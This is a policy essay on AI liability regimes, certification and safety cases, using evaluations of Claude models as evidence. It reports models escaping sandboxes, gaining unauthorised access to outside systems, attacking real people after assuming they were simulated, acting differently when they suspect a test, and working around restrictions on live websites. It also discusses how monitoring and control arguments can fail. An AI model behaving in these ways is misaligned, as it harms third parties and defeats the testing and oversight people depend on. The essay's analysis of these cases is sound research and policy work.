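The easiest thing for the certifier to confirm would be that Anthropic took the prescribed steps, because tests leave logs. But a developer may not know everything in its own logs. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. Testers had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected the models to the internet.

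Anthropic had found these incidents by searching about 141,000 transcripts. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the search missed a further set of transcripts, which contained a fourth incident. The company noticed the gap only while gathering material for METR. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts, used Claude to review the 9.2 million that the first pass flagged, and found no other incidents as serious. A certifier who checked only that Anthropic had investigated would have approved the original July search, so that check would have done less good than METR's request for the transcripts.

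The certifier would also need to know which version of the model each test covered. METR's observations about Mythos 5.2, for example, concern an early version and date from 23 September, nearly seven weeks before the release.

Outside testers also have to take some facts on trust. When METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5 in 2025, it gave the company an "assurance checklist". According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), OpenAI's answers made METR more confident that the test results were not misleading. Such answers are useful evidence if the company is honest, but a dishonest company could give the same ones.

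Deeper access helps the tester more than it helps the public. Anthropic let METR see far more internal information for METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) than it had for the model test. Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, because that evidence might help rival developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and disclose that Anthropic had made redactions. In a lawsuit, a judge could order Anthropic to produce the missing evidence, but a safe harbour that ended the case before discovery would leave the claimant with only the published version.

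### Thresholds and promises

Safety frameworks typically set capability thresholds and require stronger safeguards for a model that crosses one. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic gathers plenty of data but decides marginal cases largely by intuition, though it usually decides them well. In one exercise, teams used Mythos 5.2 on difficult research problems, including one about viruses that infect bacteria. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' work without the model would have taken 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for work done with the earlier Opus 5.5. Mowshowitz agreed that the model had not crossed the next biology threshold, but wanted to know what result would have shown that it had. Without an answer, a certifier can confirm that Anthropic ran the exercise but has little basis for judging whether its conclusion was right.

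Mowshowitz also rejects Anthropic's decision that Mythos 5.2 did not cross the company's threshold for automated research. Anthropic made that decision even though METR had just estimated that AI was speeding up AI research at the company by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as 3. METR also thought the model probably could not fully automate AI research, which gives Anthropic some support. But a model can greatly accelerate research without automating all of it, so the disagreement depends partly on how one reads the threshold.

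In a similar dispute in February 2026, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that OpenAI's framework required for models with high cybersecurity capability. OpenAI replied that a model needed those safeguards only if it could also work autonomously for long periods, which it did not think this model could do. It conceded that the framework's wording was ambiguous. If following a framework earned legal protection, developers would have a reason to keep such ambiguities.

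Developers sometimes apply their frameworks against their own commercial interests. In September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that Astra was the first OpenAI model to reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity under the company's framework. That finding obliged the company to adopt stronger safeguards. A developer that kept its framework only for appearances would probably have avoided it.

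Evidence across the industry is sparse. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Wang, Huang and colleagues used 16 companies' published information to score them on commitments they had made to the Biden administration. OpenAI scored highest at 83%, and the average was 53%. Some companies may have done more than they published, and the commitments were general promises rather than safety frameworks.

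A developer can also avoid breaking a promise by withdrawing it. Anthropic rewrote its framework in February 2026 and dropped a commitment not to train a model unless it could guarantee adequate safeguards beforehand. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told TIME that such a commitment made little sense for one company while its competitors pressed ahead. He may be right, but an auditor who compared Anthropic's later conduct with the new framework would not count training a model without that guarantee as a breach.

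### What the behaviour tests revealed

Behaviour tests can detect large differences between models. In one of Anthropic's tests, models worked in a deliberately weakened sandbox, an environment meant to isolate them from other systems. Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios, compared with 3.1% for Mythos 5.2 and 3.3% for Opus 5.5, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Kovacs's *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes* (2026) also reports Mythos 5.2's improvement.

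The fall from 39% for Mythos 5 to 3.1% for Mythos 5.2 is too large to dismiss as noise unless Anthropic ran very few scenarios. It is good evidence that Mythos 5.2 behaves better in this kind of test. A certifier that recorded only whether the developer had run the test would treat the two models alike, so certificates should at least report the results.

Developers can learn little about rare failures even from good test results. If a model completes 1,000 independent tests without misbehaving, a standard statistical rule gives an upper limit of about 3 in 1,000 for its true failure rate, at 95% confidence. At that rate, a model handling ten million tasks a day would fail 30,000 times daily. Ruling out a failure rate above one in a million with the same confidence would take about three million tests without a failure. These calculations assume that the tests resemble real use and that the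 model behaves the same way in both.

### Evaluation awareness

That assumption is doubtful for Mythos 5.2. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tested a version of the model before its release. In 96% of cases, the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) warns more generally that several properties that help people oversee AI systems are weakening.

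A model can recognise a test without behaving differently in it, just as an employee who suspects that a customer is a mystery shopper may be equally polite to everyone else. But if the model does behave differently, its test results can be badly misleading. If two imaginary models suspected a test in 96% of test runs but in only 10% of real tasks, their results would mostly show how they behave when they suspect a test, which they rarely do in real use.

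| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Misbehaves when it suspects a test | 2% | 1% |
| Misbehaves when it does not | 2% | 26% |
| Overall rate in tests | 2% | 2% |
| Overall rate in use | 2% | 23.5% |

Models A and B both misbehave about 20 times in 1,000 test runs, so an evaluator who certified them on that total would treat them as equally safe. In real use, model B misbehaves almost 12 times as often as model A. The evaluator could tell them apart by looking only at the 40 runs in which the model did not suspect a test, where model A would misbehave about once and model B about ten times.

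The evaluator would first have to identify the runs in which the model did not suspect a test, and models do not always state their suspicions, as Anthropic acknowledged about Mythos 5. Researchers can look for signs of suspicion in a model's internal workings, but the method is still inexact. The runs without suspicion may also differ from the others in other ways, such as by having simpler tasks.

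Anthropic has measured how often evaluation awareness appears to affect what its models do. For Mythos 5.2, investigators linked internal signs of awareness to a concrete choice in 43% of transcripts from an automated audit, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) points out that the company offers little or no estimate of whether awareness made those choices better or worse, or by how much. The 43% and AISI's 96% come from different tests and measure different things, since a model can consider that it might be in a test without acting on that possibility.

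*Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (XenoSpectrum, 2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether newer models behave better because of their training or because they detect that they are being tested. The sandbox results are weak evidence for training, since Opus 5.5 showed less awareness of being tested than Mythos 5.2 in the audit but did almost as well in the sandbox. However, this compares two models on two different tests, and both models may have detected the sandbox test.

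Suspecting a test can also make a model behave worse. During an AISI cybersecurity evaluation in July 2026, Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with its task. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recreated the situation in simulations. The model frequently reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning suggests that it thought nothing was real, but a developer seeking a certificate would have an obvious reason to argue against doing so.

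### Incidents outside the planned tests

Developers also learn about behaviour from incidents that no test was designed to produce. In October 2026 Anthropic reported in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* that Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies. In most cases the model had worked around a restriction when it should have stopped. Anthropic called the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

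One of these actions was a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The police complained that Anthropic had taken two months to detect and report it, according to Fortune. A safe harbour that required prompt incident reports would have to specify whether the deadline ran from the incident or from the developer's discovery of it. If it ran from discovery, developers would gain from looking less carefully.

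These incidents show that a developer's testing can give it too favourable a picture of how its models behave. They do not provide a failure rate to compare with the sandbox test, because Anthropic did not observe every use of its models under the same conditions. Anthropic cited "increased uncertainty" in its August risk report after the disclosures about its cybersecurity tests. A certificate would need some way to reflect such a change, or a developer could rely in court on a favourable assessment that it no longer fully believed.

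### Safety cases

A safety case makes it easier to see whether the tests justify the conclusion. The developer states a claim, such as that a model is safe enough for public release, and sets out the argument and evidence for it. Reviewers can then attack a particular assumption instead of ticking off a list of tests. Industries such as aviation and nuclear power have used safety cases for decades. In *Safety Cases* (2024), Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues adapted the method to advanced AI and described four kinds of argument that a developer could make:

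- **Inability:** the model is not capable of causing a catastrophe.
- **Control:** the model could not get past the safeguards even if it tried.
- **Trustworthiness:** the model could cause a catastrophe but would not.
- **Deference:** other AI systems, which people have good reason to trust, judge the model to be safe.

The evidence on Claude models suggests that the first three arguments become harder to make as models improve. Inability is difficult to show once a model succeeds at most of the available tests. Control often depends on monitoring a model's actions and reasoning, and AISI thinks this monitoring is becoming less reliable. Trustworthiness is judged from behaviour tests, so the argument depends on whether the model acts the same way when it does not suspect a test. Deference still requires somebody to show first that the other AI systems are trustworthy.

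A developer can combine the argument that a model is unlikely to attempt something catastrophic with the argument that controls would probably stop it. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the model would make an attempt and a 10% chance that it could get past the controls. If the two are independent, the chance of a catastrophe is 1%. But a model that was good at hiding bad intentions from testers might also be good at hiding its actions from monitors. If it would get past the controls half the time when it made an attempt, the chance would be 5%. The developer therefore has to defend the assumption of independence as well as the two estimates.

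OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) says developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, a method that rewards a model for successful results. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star", because new abilities make AI models harder to analyse than aircraft or reactors. By November, OpenAI had introduced safety cases and required a review before a model moved from research to staff use and another before public release. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* sets out different protections for each stage, starting with containment during research. OpenAI's caution about its own documents is a reason for courts not to treat them as proof of safety.

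Safety cases can also become cosmetic, as compliance programmes have. In 2006 a Nimrod, a British military aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review (2009) found that the aircraft's safety case had missed the main dangers, largely because the people preparing it assumed the Nimrod was already safe. The manufacturer, the Ministry of Defence and an independent adviser had all been involved in the safety case. An AI developer is under more pressure to reach a favourable conclusion, because it cannot release its product until it does.

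### Levels of assurance

A certificate is more informative if it specifies how closely the auditor looked. *Frontier AI Auditing*, the January 2026 proposal for outside audits, defines four AI Assurance Levels for this purpose. At the lowest, auditors examine particular systems for a limited time. At the highest, they verify a company's claims continuously, using methods that should work even if the company tries to deceive them. The proposal recommends the lowest level as a baseline for frontier developers and the second as a near-term goal for the most advanced ones.

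METR's test of Mythos 5.2 appears to belong near the bottom of this scale, since METR had limited access and relied partly on what Anthropic told it. Labelling it that way would stop a developer from presenting a short outside test as a full investigation, and would not be a criticism of METR.

Moving up the scale would mostly provide better evidence of what the developer did. An auditor with complete access to Anthropic's logs in July could have found the missing transcripts, but could not have learned from them how a model would act in untested situations. Continuous auditing would help with this if auditors could compare the model's behaviour in use with its test results. It would also cost more and require access to customers' private conversations, or at least to the developer's records of them.

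### How quickly the steps could go stale

Even a sound set of tests can become inadequate as models improve. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report METR's latest estimates of AI "time horizons". A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person takes, that it completes with a 50% success rate. On METR's mainly software tasks, time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months.

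If the time horizon kept doubling every 3.6 months, task length would increase about threefold while a standard was being revised over six months, tenfold over a year and a hundredfold over two years. California has given its agency almost 16 months from the signing of Senate Bill 813 to set requirements for IVOs, long enough for a 20-fold increase.

The doubling time of METR's time horizons seems fairly reliable. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, which would mean growth of about eightfold to thirteenfold a year. The horizons were much less certain, because a systematic error in the human times could move them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. ErnestScribbler could not rule out that METR had used more skilled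 people to time the harder tasks, which could also change the doubling time.

A tenfold longer time horizon does not mean that a model is ten times as dangerous. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the tasks are self-contained and have clear success criteria, unlike most real work. The human completion times come from skilled people who are new to the project, so an experienced employee might be much faster. A 50% success rate is also weak evidence of whether a model could complete a dangerous plan that allowed no mistakes. Progress on tasks that require judgement is harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's staff found none of the evaluations that AI models designed for them useful, but they rated the newest models as borderline on that task and models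 from a year earlier as clearly inadequate.

Safety steps also become outdated at different rates. A duty to report incidents could remain useful for years, while a capability test becomes much less informative once models pass nearly all of it. METR's own tests are more direct evidence of this than the doubling time. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) described its recently expanded set of tasks as nearly saturated. In May METR warned that the set could not reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours. In June METR (2026) tested Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not establish an upper limit on the model's abilities. By November it had added harder tasks, on which public models reached time horizons of up to 27 hours.

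A law that named METR's tasks in February would therefore have required an inadequate test within months. It could instead have required developers to use tasks hard enough that the model still failed some. A developer could meet that requirement just by adding a few impossible tasks, so a certifier would have to judge whether the failures showed a real limit on the model's dangerous abilities.

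## Other ways to combine safety processes with liability

A legislature can give a developer's safety work some legal weight without letting it defeat every claim. The main proposals differ in which claims they limit, who judges the safety work, and what happens to a developer that does none. Critics of all these proposals would rather make developers pay for the harm their models cause, no matter how careful the developers were.

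### Private governance and regulatory markets

Dean Ball, a policy analyst who later worked on the White House's AI Action Plan, proposed a narrower liability shield than the one in California's original bill in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025). A government commission would license private bodies to write safety standards and audit developers against them. A developer that opted in and passed would be protected from tort claims over its customers' misuse of its models, unless it had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. The commission could revoke the licence of a private body that ignored violations.

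Ball's best argument is that lawsuits are a poor way to make AI policy. Judges and juries would set the rules one accident at a time, often without technical knowledge, and developers would learn what the law required only after somebody had been hurt. Developers also have the least control over events in cases of misuse.

But a developer does control how easy its model is to misuse. Under Ball's scheme, someone injured because a developer carelessly left out a cheap safeguard would have no claim against that developer. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) points out that nuclear operators, by contrast, remain liable for harm done by third parties if the operators' security was inadequate. The commission might also hesitate to revoke a licence if doing so would end several large developers' protection at once.

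In *Regulatory Markets* (2023), Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, propose that governments set the outcomes they want and require companies to buy oversight from licensed private regulators. For example, a government might set a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars and let the private regulators compete over how to achieve it. Because companies would have to take part, the scheme does not need a liability shield to attract them.

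Under this approach, the government decides how much risk is acceptable, and competition serves only to find better methods. However, the government must be able to measure outcomes, and AI catastrophes, unlike car accidents, are too infrequent to count.

The way governments pay the regulators also matters. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2023) built a game-theoretic model of such a market and found that rewarding regulators only for catching unsafe behaviour could fail, because companies would adapt to how hard the regulators were looking. Paying regulators by default and withholding payment when they missed something they should have caught worked better. A government can do that only if it sometimes checks the regulators' work itself.

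### A minimum standard for the product

In *Standards for Software Liability* (2024), Jim Dempsey, who teaches cybersecurity law, suggested judging software by both the product and the process used to develop it. The law would set a floor by listing well-known, avoidable flaws, such as default passwords. A company that sold software with one of these flaws would be liable however good its procedures were. For other flaws, courts would ask whether the product was defective, but a company that had followed robust development practices would have a safe harbour for flaws that were hard to detect.

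This prevents the worst result of a pure process rule, where a company follows every step, sells something obviously unsafe and is still protected from liability. It also limits the safe harbour to flaws that even a careful company might miss.

Software engineers have spent decades cataloguing common coding flaws, but nobody has an equivalent list for AI models, whose behaviour can change with the wording of a request. A floor for AI would therefore work best for the ordinary software around a model. For instance, a rule could require that a coding agent be unable to delete live data without a person's approval. An auditor can test that without predicting the model's behaviour. A floor against deception or dangerous advice would be much harder to write.

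### Strict liability with a fallback

In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre (2025), a physicist who co-founded the advocacy group Future of Life Institute, proposes a harsher default under which developers would be strictly liable for systems that combine high autonomy, broad generality and superior intelligence. Developers of more limited and controllable systems could return to ordinary fault-based liability, but they would generally need a safety case approved by a public agency or by an auditor the agency had accredited.

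This approach is attractive because it rewards developers for safety work without taking away any rights that injured people have now. Injured people can still sue for negligence if the developer gets its approval, and they no longer have to prove negligence if it doesn't. The reward also depends on what kind of system the developer builds, so it encourages safer systems as well as better paperwork.

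Its weaknesses are both political and technical. A legislature would have to impose strict liability before it could offer an exemption, and developers would lobby to keep the exemption and drop the strict liability. The agency would also face the problems with safety cases described earlier, and a developer could save a great deal of money by getting a weak safety case approved.

### Caps on the nuclear model

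Kierans and colleagues propose that a federal body certify AI developers' safety practices. They suggest that a cap on liability, like the one the Price-Anderson Act of 1957 gives the American nuclear industry, could persuade developers to seek certification voluntarily. A cap makes a developer's largest possible liability predictable, which helps it find insurers and investors, but the developer still pays in full for accidents whose damages fall below the cap.

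But the nuclear cap comes with obligations. A plant needs a federal licence to operate, and its operator must carry about $500m of private insurance. If an accident's damage exceeds that, the operators of all the country's large reactors must contribute to a pool, which brings the total cover to roughly $16bn. For serious accidents, operators also give up many of their usual legal defences, so victims do not have to prove negligence. An AI law that copied only the cap would limit developers' liability without imposing these obligations.

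Kierans and colleagues acknowledge that a cap on liability does not limit the actual harm. Victims or taxpayers have to bear any losses above the cap. They also describe research on Japan before the 2011 Fukushima disaster, which found that important safety problems had persisted despite formal compliance. Certification did not prevent this, even in a licensed industry with few operators.

### The case against any shield

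Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, makes the fullest case for more liability in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024). In a negligence case, a court usually asks whether the developer omitted a particular precaution. Weil thinks this misses much of the danger from advanced AI, because nobody yet knows which precautions would make such a system safe, and releasing it at all may be careless. A strictly liable developer also has to weigh whether to release the system, using everything it knows about its model.

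Strict liability cannot deter a catastrophe that would bankrupt the developer, so Weil would add punitive damages in smaller cases. Suppose a release has a 1% chance of a $100m accident, which the developer could pay for, and a one-in-100,000 chance of a $1tn catastrophe, which it mostly could not. The expected harm from the catastrophe is $10m. A court could make the developer take that into account by adding $1bn to the damages whenever the smaller accident happened, because a 1% chance of paying $1bn has an expected cost of $10m.

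The main difficulty is that no test could reliably distinguish a one-in-100,000 chance from a one-in-a-million chance, for which the right award would be $100m. American courts also generally award punitive damages only for conduct much worse than carelessness, and the Supreme Court has said that such awards should rarely reach ten times compensatory damages. Weil's proposal would therefore probably need legislation, and might still face a constitutional challenge.

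Courts seem unlikely to adopt strict liability for AI on their own. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, does not expect them to if they see AI as socially useful, according to Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026). Calo says negligence law can still push companies towards better testing, as it has in computer security.

Several bills would settle the matter by statute. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026), a model bill for states published in July, would classify frontier AI development as an abnormally dangerous activity, as courts do with blasting. A developer would be strictly liable if its model killed at least 100 people, seriously injured at least 500, did more than $1bn of property damage or significantly disrupted critical infrastructure. Following industry practice would be no defence.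 The bill omits the fallback that Aguirre proposed. By contrast, Illinois Senate Bill 3444 would have removed most liability for catastrophes of about this size.

The institute's summary, *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), argues that victims cannot prove negligence when only a few companies have access to the evidence. That is a good argument, but it applies equally to an accident that kills 90 people, whose families would still have to prove fault.

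In October 2026, Representative Lori Trahan released a discussion draft of the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct (CLAIM) Act (Targeted News Service). It would make developers liable for harm even if they had taken reasonable care, according to *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026). The draft is meant to help third parties sue when an AI agent harms them (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). Trahan also sponsors the FRONTIER Act, which relies on audits, and evidently does not think passing an audit should protect a developer from liability.

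The SAFE AI Act would combine safety requirements with liability. Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published an outline of the bill in November. It would require safety frameworks and incident reports from frontier developers and let states adopt stronger rules (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026)). Hashim and colleagues report that the discussion draft would also make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. The prescribed steps would be a minimum duty, and a developer that completed them would still be liable for such actions.

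The Trump administration also favours liability, but under existing law. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress in September that the best guarantee of safety was to make creators liable for what they build. *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026) reports that existing law may be inadequate for this, since few precedents establish how careful developers must be or how they should share responsibility with businesses that use their models. The main federal hacking law requires proof of intent, which is hard to attribute to anyone when an AI agent acts on its own. Weil warned that an agent could do something that would be a crime for a human, "and yet no one could be liable".

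Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, would keep negligence but add a "malfunction doctrine", a middle course between a liability shield and strict liability. If a model did something that closely resembled a crime or plainly violated what users could legitimately expect, the claimant could take the case to a jury without further evidence of what the developer had done wrong. This would help with the evidence problem, though a jury could still clear a developer that had been careful.

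### Innovation, small developers and open models

Opponents of strict liability reply that it would discourage useful products. The evidence from other industries is mixed. Viscusi and Moore (1993) found that American manufacturers facing higher product liability costs spent more on research and development, apparently to make their products safer, but spent less when the costs were very high. Moderate liability may therefore encourage innovation, but nobody knows at what level it would start to discourage innovation in AI.

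Medical implants offer a closer parallel. In the late 1980s and early 1990s, patients sued DuPont over jaw implants that contained a few cents' worth of its Teflon. DuPont won most of the cases, but it and other suppliers stopped selling materials to implant makers. Galasso and Luo (2022) found that implant patenting then fell sharply relative to patenting of other medical devices, while patenting of the materials did not. Like Teflon, a frontier model is a general-purpose input that other companies build into products. Its developer might respond to liability by refusing to serve hospitals, where mistakes can lead to large damages, while continuing to sell to advertisers.

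The parallel is imperfect because DuPont had no say in the implants' design, while an AI developer decides much of how its model behaves. Congress responded in 1998 with a kind of safe harbour, protecting suppliers of implant materials that met the agreed specifications. Patients could still sue the implant manufacturer, whereas people injured by an AI product might find that the company that built it was a start-up with little money.

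Small developers are easier to protect, and the institute's model bill does this by covering only companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. It exempts universities and businesses that use or adapt frontier models, and cancels contracts that make those businesses pay the developer's damages. Senator Marsha Blackburn's draft bill of March 2026 would be harder on such businesses, because it would treat any that substantially modified an AI product as its developer, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026). Immunity for frontier developers might not help small companies, because injured people would then have more reason to sue the small company that deployed the model.

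Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are the hardest case. Once a developer has released the weights, it cannot monitor users, fix a fault or withdraw the model. The model bill would make the developer strictly liable for reasonably foreseeable catastrophes for five years after release, including those caused by models that others derived from the original. Supporters can argue that an irreversible decision calls for more care. But the developer would be liable for what strangers do, and could avoid this liability for future models only by not releasing their weights. Researchers and small companies would then lose a useful resource, while foreign developers beyond the reach of American courts could still release open-weight models. A less drastic rule would hold developers liable only for negligence if they had tested how easily others could remove the safeguards.

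### What insurers will cover

Insurance could make strict liability compatible with innovation by turning an unpredictable loss into a regular cost. It could also improve certification, because an insurer that approves a bad model has to pay the claims, whereas rating agencies kept their fees even when they approved bad bonds.

A small market for AI insurance exists. In 2025, Armilla, a Canadian company, began selling policies backed by insurers at Lloyd's of London that cover losses when AI tools perform badly. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, an American start-up, combines insurance for AI agents with audits against its own safety standard. These policies suit businesses that sell or use AI products better than they suit frontier developers.

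Mainstream insurers have been retreating from AI risks. In late 2025 the Financial Times reported that several, including Great American and W.R. Berkley, had asked regulators to let them exclude AI from some business policies. Verisk, which drafts standard wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. The Financial Times had also reported that OpenAI had arranged cover of up to $300m for new AI risks, though one source said the figure was much lower. Either amount is small compared with the $1bn catastrophes in the model bill.

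Insurers worry most about many customers suffering losses at once. Suppose an insurer sells 1,000 policies of $10m each, and each customer has a 1% chance of a total loss each year. If the losses are independent, the insurer can expect to pay about $100m a year and will rarely pay much more. But if all the customers use the same model and one faulty update affects them all, the insurer could owe $10bn. Good testing can lower the chance of such an update, but the insurer still needs enough capital to survive one.

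Governments have dealt with similar risks by sharing the largest losses, as the United States has done for terrorism since 2002. They could do the same for AI and require developers to carry insurance up to a fixed amount, which Weil also supports. That would give a private insurer a reason to care about the developer's safety and ensure that victims of a larger accident received some compensation. But insurers would have little history to base their prices on, so early premiums might reflect their caution more than the developer's safety.

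### Lost hospital records under five rules

Suppose a hospital's IT contractor uses a certified coding agent to update the hospital's systems. The agent deletes patient records and their backups, costing the hospital $50m. The developer had completed every prescribed step before release, but a month before the incident, its staff had reported that the agent had deleted a database in a similar way.

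The result depends on what the developer did with that report. It might have investigated at once and issued a repair that competent engineers expected to work. It might have left the report unread, although a reasonable developer would have acted on it and prevented the loss. Or its senior managers might have kept selling the agent after confirming that it could destroy live data. The table shows what the developer would pay in each case, assuming the hospital can prove the facts.

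| Rule | Prompt repair that failed | Report left unread | Danger confirmed and ignored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immunity | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Affirmative defence, except for recklessness | $0 | $0 | $50m |
| Rebuttable presumption of due care | $0 | $50m | $50m |
| Strict liability, with a fallback to negligence | $0 with an approved safety case, $50m without | $50m | $50m |
| Strict liability capped at $20m | $20m | $20m | $20m |

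The hospital bears any loss the developer does not pay for, unless its insurer or the contractor covers it. The hospital might have a good claim against the contractor, for example for letting the agent reach the backups, but a small contractor is unlikely to have $50m.

Under the affirmative defence, a developer is better protected if a report goes unread than if managers take it seriously enough to investigate, so it has a reason to keep such reports away from anyone senior. The presumption and the fallback avoid this because ordinary carelessness is enough for liability. They produce the same payments if the developer has an approved safety case. If it has none, it faces ordinary negligence law under the presumption and strict liability under the fallback, so the fallback gives it a stronger reason to do the safety work.

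American courts often reject negligence claims for purely financial losses, but the table assumes that they would treat the deleted records as damaged property. If courts instead saw only a financial loss, Ramakrishnan's proposals could matter here too, because they would extend the duty of care to such losses when a model behaves much as a human wrongdoer would.

The rules also affect what the developer does when the report arrives. Suppose the agent then has a 10% chance of causing the $50m loss, and suspending it for repairs would cost $3m. Suspension is worthwhile because it prevents $5m of expected harm. A strictly liable developer with no cap would suspend the agent. Suspension would save a developer with a $20m cap only $2m in expected damages, and would save an immune developer nothing, so both would keep selling. Under a presumption, the developer would suspend the agent if it thought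 the hospital had more than a 60% chance of proving carelessness, and the hospital's chances would depend heavily on whether its lawyers saw the report.

The newer bills would not all help the hospital. Its $50m loss is far below the model bill's $1bn threshold, although the hospital could try to argue that the deletion significantly disrupted critical infrastructure. The CLAIM Act and the SAFE AI Act seem to fit the case better, since the agent's action was unintended and the hospital was not the developer's customer. If the hospital had bought the agent directly, it might not count as a third party, and its claim could depend on its contract with the developer.
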